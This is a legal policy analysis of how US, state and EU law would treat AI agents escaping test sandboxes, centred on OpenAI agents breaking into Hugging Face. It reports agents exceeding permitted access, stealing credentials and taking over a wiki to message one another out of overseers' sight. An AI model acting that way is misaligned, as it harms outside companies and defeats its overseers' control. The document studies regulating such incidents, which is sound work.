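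This leaves a large gap between the lightest and heaviest responses. A developer that let agents reach the internet three times in two months would have to file reports and might face an extra assessment. In early July, the most helpful response would have been a modest order to keep the developer's tests offline until it had repaired the sandbox. The Secretary could not issue that order unless the failures also threatened a catastrophe.

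### The price in state law

In exchange for these duties, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure of catastrophic risks. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* welcomed the bill as an answer to the criticism of the earlier draft.

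The bill would preempt state law on a narrower subject than the draft would, but without the draft's three-year limit. The sponsors want the bill to displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, argued for uniform standards over a patchwork of state rules.

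For escapes like those of 2026, this would be a good trade at first, because the federal definition of an incident covers more than the state definitions do, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue over violations. The disadvantages would come later. California's AB 1, with its 24-hour deadline and evaluators inside the largest developers, covers areas that the bill would close to the states, and only Congress could widen the federal definition if it turned out to be too narrow.

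The timing of the federal proposal also needs fixing. The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting system. For up to six months, developers might have no working duty to report incidents to anyone. New York's law offers a gentler solution by letting the state's new AI office accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, as Davis Polk's *New York Joins California in Regulating Development of Frontier AI Models* explains.

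### Testing and voluntary access

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced models, and developers would have to take part before releasing one. The Act's very broad definition of loss of control is less of a problem for a testing programme than it would be for a reporting duty, since evaluators can look for many kinds of behaviour at once. But a model could escape while its developer is still testing it, before it reaches the programme's main checkpoint at release.

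The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an executive order of June 2026 under which companies can give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Government testers might discover that a model is good at escaping, but they would not necessarily learn that it had already escaped.

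The administration has also used older powers when it was worried enough. In June it issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Claude Mythos and Fable. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from improvised orders by limiting the government's freedom to issue them.

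### One escape under every text

Suppose a company of OpenAI's size is testing an unreleased model. The model breaks out of its sandbox, reaches the internet and steals passwords from another company. Staff find out the next day. Nobody is hurt, the repairs cost $2 million, and the model openly describes everything it does in its reasoning. The table treats each text as if it were in force.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Must the developer report it? | Deadline for a reportable incident | Does it reach internal models? |
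|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | No: no injury and no deception | 15 days | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Replaced by the amendment | Probably: unrequested behaviour and failed controls | 72 hours | Yes, with a link to New York |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours | Probably, with a link to New York |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours | Probably |
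| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Probably, as a loss of control | 72 hours | Yes, explicitly |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill in the Senate | No: it relies on testing | None | Mainly before release |
| White House arrangements | Voluntary | No | None | Only if the company offers access |

If the escape had caused one person to break an arm, SB 53 would have required a report, and the New York and Illinois laws probably would have too. The injury would not have changed the result under the FRONTIER Act. If the model had hidden its actions from the company's monitors, the state laws might have applied even without an injury.

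### The bill after the elections

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has made little visible progress. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925*, still showed it in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Subramanyam had hoped the committee would debate and amend it that month. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

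Politics explains some of the delay. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in mid-September that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterm elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating another bill.

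Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick, 2026) suggests that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trahan will then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, which may make the bill's preemption of state laws harder to keep. The bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

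## Does the EU AI Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The EU AI Act probably covered the attack on Hugging Face, because one of the two OpenAI models involved was already on sale in Europe. If the agents had run only on unreleased models, OpenAI would have had a good argument that the Act did not apply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reads the law more broadly, and the courts have not settled the question.

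The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 sets extra duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and places it on the market. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must:

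- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties depends on a malicious user. The Act's preamble mentions both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the large-scale harms that providers must address, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

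The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The Hugging Face intrusion might count as serious harm to property, although the Act does not define "serious", so the lack of injuries matters less than it does in California.

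The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to a separate duty for high-risk AI systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### What the Code of Practice adds

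Article 55 is short, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply with it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. They must assess any other risk only if their own review finds it systemic. A signatory therefore cannot leave out loss of control on the grounds that it is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did something close to that when it set no levels for long-range autonomy or self-replication.

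The Code defines loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Losing any one of these abilities is enough, and the model need not have hidden anything or pursued an aim of its own. In July, OpenAI could still have shut its agents down, but it was not reliably directing them.

Signatories must consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. The Code's list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, acting without reasonable regard for the law, and colluding with other AI systems. All three appeared in the July attack, a year after the experts finished the list. The requirement to consider propensities is the clearest departure from misuse rules in any of the laws discussed so far, because most misuse rules cover only what a model can do.

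The Code gives propensities less weight when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, the company must set measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must define the tiers by capability and may add propensities. It must also leave a safety margin, since tests can miss capabilities and safeguards can fail. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it may not develop, sell or use the model until it has reduced the risk.

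In principle, this could stop a dangerous series of tests, but each company writes its own tiers and judges its own models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has exploratory tiers for loss of control and limited coverage of internal models, which is hard to reconcile with a code that calls for measurable tiers and applies during development.

Assessments are also timed around a model's release. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market. Earlier in development, companies can run lighter tests at points they choose, such as a new stage of training or a change in the tools a model can use. According to BCLP, a law firm, signatories must also send the AI Office a report on the model before its release. A company might therefore never do the full assessment for a research model it does not intend to sell.

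Outside evaluation follows the same schedule. Before release, a signatory must get qualified independent evaluators to test the model for systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed assessment, or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. These evaluators might well notice that a model tends to break out of sandboxes, but the developer will probably have already run its own hacking tests, when an escape is most likely.

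Two other parts of the Code fit the 2026 incidents better. Its security rules treat the model as a possible insider threat that could copy itself out of the company's systems or commit sabotage, and they call for sandboxes as one defence. The Code also requires a company to review its whole safety framework after a serious incident or a near miss that probably shows a risk to be unacceptable. The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June were arguably near misses of this kind. But the company decides what a near miss shows, and the Code does not require it to report near misses to the AI Office.

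### Who has signed, and what binds the rest

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office. Signing does not in itself prove compliance. The Code is a guide to the Act and cannot extend it, so if Article 55 does not apply to a model under test, the Code's broader language about development is only a voluntary promise. The Commission can take such promises into account when it sets a fine, but it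 can impose a fine only for a breach of the Act.

### Five days to report a break-in

The Code turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights | 5 days |
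| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

After the first report, the company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

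The second row fits the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July. It may also have had to report an earlier incident. By 5 July, its staff knew that agents had taken administrator-level control of the company's package server. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI should have reported it by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that an internal server problem was not serious, or that the Act did not apply to the models responsible.

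OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September) found that the company had been less open about other cases. In one of them, in May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempt. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report.

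Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another incident to the EU. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and written about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, had confirmed that OpenAI filed a report but would not say when it had arrived. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident.

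Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. The law leaves room for that reading, because using someone else's website as a message board causes little measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered both cases, which points to a weakness in any reporting duty of this kind, because the deadline does not start until the company knows what its model has done.

### The case that the Act exempts testing

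Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Scannell thought the law's drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests.

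Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published in August by the German think tank cep, argued that the attack probably fell outside Article 55's duty to report, which applies to providers of models on the market. OpenAI had not released the model, and the evaluation was internal. Küsters called this a structural gap, because developers do their most demanding tests before release. Aviation regulators avoid the same gap by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial flights.

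The Act's definitions also support the view that it doesn't cover a model that escapes during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company is using for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time, for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity. An agent that breaks into a company's servers is not supplying that company with a model. The Act's other trigger, putting something into service, applies only to AI systems, and Scannell called applying it to an agent that escapes during development "a bit of a stretch."

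Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less certain. He described the Act as product legislation and said that experts disagree about how far the AI Office can use its powers while a developer is still testing a model (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). That disagreement reflects the assumption that harm occurs after a model is released, which Kwon and Casper traced to product legislation.

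### The Commission's case

The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", and its July 2025 guidelines for providers take the same position. But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, in remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reports that the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

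The best textual support for this view is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's *development*. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The preamble also calls for appropriate measures over a model's entire lifecycle. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen well before anyone outside the company uses the model.

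Under these provisions, there is a good case that the Act covers a model that escapes during testing if the company later sells it. Once the company releases the model, it has to answer for risks it created or ignored during development. The case is much weaker for a model that never goes on sale, because the company may never become its provider.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this limit does not seem to apply to an agent that escapes onto the open internet. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which a company runs to gather data and check that the system complies. OpenAI did not choose to try out its agents on Hugging Face, so their activity there does not seem to fit that definition.

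A better argument is that the testing exemption stops protecting the developer once its agents leave the sandbox, because breaking into another company is not testing. The comparison with a virus illustrates this. The argument also fits the exemption's purpose, since legislators could exempt tests because a test was not supposed to affect anyone outside the laboratory.

But even if a court agreed and the exemption no longer applied, the Commission would still have to explain why Article 55 applies to a model that its developer never put on the market. The official's remark about an effect on the EU market is close to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on that market, but a model can affect a market without anyone having placed it there. The Act does apply to some foreign AI systems if people in the EU use their output, but that provision does not mention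 models, and Hugging Face was not really using the agents' output.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol matters

In the Hugging Face case, the Commission may not have to win this argument. Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market there, so OpenAI had to secure it and report serious incidents. The exemption for tests done before a model reaches the market does not clearly cover a new test of a model already on sale.

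An incident counts if a model led to the harm even indirectly, so it would not help OpenAI much to object that Sol powered only about 5% of the agents. Objecting that Sol's safeguards were reduced for the test would not help much either, because the Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later changes to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

Those guidelines could also bring the research model behind the other 95% under the Act. They count everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If OpenAI built the research model from the same run as a product on sale, the Commission could argue that the two were legally one model, which had been on the market all along. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a court might hesitate to treat a model as a product if OpenAI never meant to release it.

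In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future incidents may not be. That seems right, but it is an odd way for a safety law to work, because whether the AI Office hears about an attack could depend on whether the developer happened to include a commercial model in the test.

| Model under test | Narrow reading of the Act | Commission's reading |
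|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, already on sale in the EU | Probably covered | Covered |
| OpenAI's research model, never meant for release | Not covered | Covered once its escape affected the EU market |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tested in January and released later | Test exempt; duties begin with release | Duties apply from training onwards, but enforcement over the test itself requires an effect on the EU market |

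### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission has asked for information but has not yet accused either company of breaking the Act. The main steps, all in 2026, were:

- 2 August: The AI Office's enforcement powers begin.
- 10 August: A regulation on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may lead to fines enters into force, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.
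- Early September: The Commission sends its first requests on safety and security to a group of leading developers that it does not name.
- 9 October: The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, holds a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.
- 14 October: Euronews reports that the AI Office has sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins.
- 25 November: The Commission describes the questions it put to the two companies.
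- 4 December: Bloomberg reports that formal investigations of both companies could open within weeks.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the September requests covered how developers stop people *or other AI systems* from stealing their models, outside evaluators' access, and the monitoring of models after release. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

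OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient. The AI Office later asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. If they answered fully, the AI Office would learn of escapes that no reporting duty clearly covers. The panel's experts had worried that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report.

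The latest news report, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), said on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. The decision to open formal investigations could slip to January. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That approach would rely on the duty to assess risks from development, the Commission's best textual argument, and would avoid the harder question of whether an escaped model has entered the market.

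According to Soares, Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Neither the Commission's November statement nor Stanciuc's article mentions a case against Google.

### What the Commission could impose

A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures.

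OpenAI and Anthropic could object to fines for anything that happened before 2 August, when the provision on fines took effect. The duties applied in July, but the Hugging Face attack and all four of Anthropic's known break-ins happened before the August date. The Commission could more easily justify fines for failures that continued afterwards, such as a missing incident report or a risk assessment that still ignored the tendency of models to escape. An incomplete reply to its October questions would be easier still to penalise, because the penalty would not depend on whether the Act covers testing.

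Besides imposing fines, the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the company withdraw or recall it. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act in the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing. Those powers may be sufficient for models on the market, but a recall has no effect on a model that isn't for sale, and OpenAI had already shut down its research model by 25 July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, similarly told Soares that a company can say it has fixed the problem or moved on to another model.

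Pandit suggested that regulators specify what else they might require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has dealt with the safety problem. The Act may give the Commission a basis for this, since the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk, but only after evaluating the model and finding serious grounds for concern about systemic risk. That procedure could improve a company's next round of tests. It would have been too slow for early July, when OpenAI restarted its evaluations within days of discovering the compromised server.

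## Can existing computer-crime, consumer and liability law fill the gap?

General law applies to OpenAI whether or not a model is on the market, so it avoids a question that has troubled the European Commission. But laws against hacking fit the Hugging Face attack badly, because they depend on what a person knew or intended. Consumer-protection law and negligence fit better, because carelessness can be enough for liability. Nearly all of this law works only after someone has been harmed.

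### Nobody chose the target

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. California's equivalent covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. If a criminal had told an AI agent to break into Hugging Face, either law would have applied easily, because the criminal would have chosen the target and used the agent as a hacking tool.

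In July the agents chose the target themselves. If 700 human employees had done the same at work, a court could in principle have attributed their intentions to their employer. A software agent is not a legal person, so there may be no intention to attribute. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) warns that companies could escape liability this way by using AI in place of people, and argues for judging companies by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care.

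### The nonprofit's case under the hacking law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The simplest way to attribute the attack to OpenAI is to treat the agents as its tools. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs this way, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January. Under this law, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system "autonomously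 caused the harm".

AB 316 removes an obvious excuse, but LASST must still prove everything the hacking law requires, including intent. The fact that a tool caused damage does not show that its owner intended it. If the head flies off a builder's hammer and breaks a neighbour's window, the builder caused the damage but did not knowingly break the window.

LASST's best argument is that California's law also covers causing a computer to be accessed. OpenAI knowingly started the agents, so the dispute would be about what else it had to know. If it only had to know that its agents were getting onto outside systems, the forbidden internet access that staff noticed in May is strong evidence. LASST's case is much weaker if OpenAI had to know about the break-in at Hugging Face.

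OpenAI's decision to restart the tests in July, days after finding that agents had taken over its package server, looks reckless, but recklessness about access is not enough under either law. The CFAA's offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer.

Wilful blindness comes closer, because courts treat it as a form of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must have believed a fact was probably true and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The warnings help LASST argue that OpenAI had that belief. OpenAI's failure to run its usual monitors on these tests looks more like an oversight than a deliberate attempt to avoid knowing, though internal documents could show otherwise.

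Different people at OpenAI also knew different things, and its incident-response leaders had not heard about the agents' message board in early July. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what a company's employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining what several people innocently knew. Even OpenAI's combined knowledge may not be enough here, because the company seems not to have known until 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards.

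I think the claim under California's law is arguable and a federal criminal case would probably fail. A second attack of the same kind would be easier to attribute to OpenAI, which now knows what such agents can do. Either law would be harder to apply to Anthropic's break-ins, because Anthropic believed its tests had no internet connection.

Another problem for LASST is that it was not the victim. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue directly under California's hacking law, and Hugging Face has not done so. LASST instead sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST must show that it lost money or property, and it says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the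 attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted diverted staff time as a loss if an organisation was responding to a threat to its mission and not just preparing a lawsuit. That helps LASST, though OpenAI can still question whether the hours were necessary.

LASST is seeking an injunction, not damages. The order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, or causing such access, including through AI agents. The word "knowingly" raises the problem of intent again, because another unexpected escape might not violate the order. LASST has also asked for a broader ban on unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which could cover how OpenAI runs its tests. Its complaints about those tests include the disabled safeguards and the tasks that agents could not solve as intended.

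OpenAI accepts that the attack was a serious incident but calls the suit "completely without merit". The case is at an early stage.

### What each kind of law requires

Hacking law is unusually demanding about the defendant's state of mind. The other laws that plaintiffs could use have different obstacles.

| Law | What a plaintiff must show about OpenAI | Main difficulty in the Hugging Face case |
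|---|---|---|
| CFAA | It intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | No employee chose Hugging Face |
| California's hacking law | It knowingly accessed a computer without permission, or caused access to it | Staff apparently did not know about the attack while it was happening |
| Consumer-protection law | Its practices were unfair or deceptive | Linking the tests, or its statements about safety, to harm that the law covers |
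| Public nuisance | It unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares | The agents mainly harmed one company |
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care | Hugging Face's known losses were mostly financial |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | It carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, however carefully | Better containment would probably have prevented the harm |

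### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. Bonta said developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks "either during model testing and development" or after release, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

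On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI Group, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation for unfair competition and public nuisance. These claims do not require the state to prove that anyone meant to break into Hugging Face. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state as dismissing "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state blames OpenAI's decision to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues had also argued for focusing on a company's decisions.

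The state also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying its safeguards were strong while ignoring its own policies and evidence that those safeguards were inadequate (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A court could treat a misleading safety claim in any public document as a violation of consumer law, which could make voluntary safety frameworks more binding than they look. But a company could protect itself by promising less, as it could under SB 53.

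Public nuisance is the more ambitious claim. It traditionally covers harms like polluted water or a blocked road, but a California appeals court extended it in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), holding paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. Bonta has to argue that unsafe AI testing threatens the public in a similar way. Smalley reports that, according to the state, OpenAI officials said they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A pattern makes a stronger nuisance case than a single attack on one company, but Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the Guardian's report of the figure did not explain what the incidents were.

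The state is seeking an order to stop the unfair practices, repayment of the money people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as violations by each of two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Penalties for deception can be much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual misleading communications about pelvic implants. OpenAI could therefore face larger penalties for its statements about safety than for its sandbox.

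OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The complaint about fairness has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations. But the reply does not help OpenAI argue that the attack was unforeseeable, and OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* had warned in 2025 that a model with strong hacking skills might bypass its sandbox.

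On 22 November Bonta repeated the accusation that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether either claim can succeed.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the agency is looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and also plans to seek information from METR.

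A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and its benefits do not outweigh it. Because likely harm is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. It has often used its power over unfair practices against companies with poor cybersecurity, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) that it could. That case involved a hotel group that had failed to keep hackers out of its systems, whereas OpenAI failed to contain its own agents. Hugging Face's users could not have avoided either kind of failure, but the FTC would still have to show that it caused them substantial harm or was likely to.

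On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also reportedly plans to compel senior executives to testify. It has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, so they have no remedy to contest yet. In a first case of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order to change a company's practices, with fines if the company later violates it.

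### Negligence and the value of a warning

Negligence law fits the attack better than hacking law does. A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm that the law compensates. The agents' intentions don't matter, because a court would judge how carefully people designed and ran the test.

Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping its cyber tests offline in early July until it had a stronger sandbox would have cost OpenAI $2 million, and that an escape would cost outsiders $50 million. Keeping the tests offline would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an escape by more than 4 percentage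 points, since 4% of $50 million is $2 million.

Before May, OpenAI might honestly have estimated the total chance of an escape at below 4%. By 7 July, after two months of warnings, that estimate would have been hard to defend. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about, so a court would have to decide whether that was enough. If OpenAI consciously disregarded a known danger, a court could add punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the cost of the harm.

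A company that fails to look for warnings may still be liable for negligence. A court can consider what a reasonable developer would have known as well as what the company actually knew, so failing to monitor the system could itself be negligent. This is an important advantage over hacking law, under which ignorance may be a good defence.

Hugging Face would still face obstacles if it sued. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover purely financial losses through negligence claims, because the leak had not injured the businesses' owners or damaged their property. A court might also treat stolen credentials and investigation costs as purely financial losses. OpenAI could also seek to reduce any damages by arguing that Hugging Face was partly at fault because credentials had been exposed online.

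OpenAI would gain less from showing that its rivals tested models in the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held that a whole industry can be careless. That case concerned tugboats, most of which had no radio to receive storm warnings.

### Should the developer pay even if it was careful?

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm without proof of carelessness. American courts apply it to defective products and to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Product liability has little application to a model under test because the developer has not supplied it to anyone. Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence and strict liability, but that case is about ChatGPT, which is on sale to the public (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

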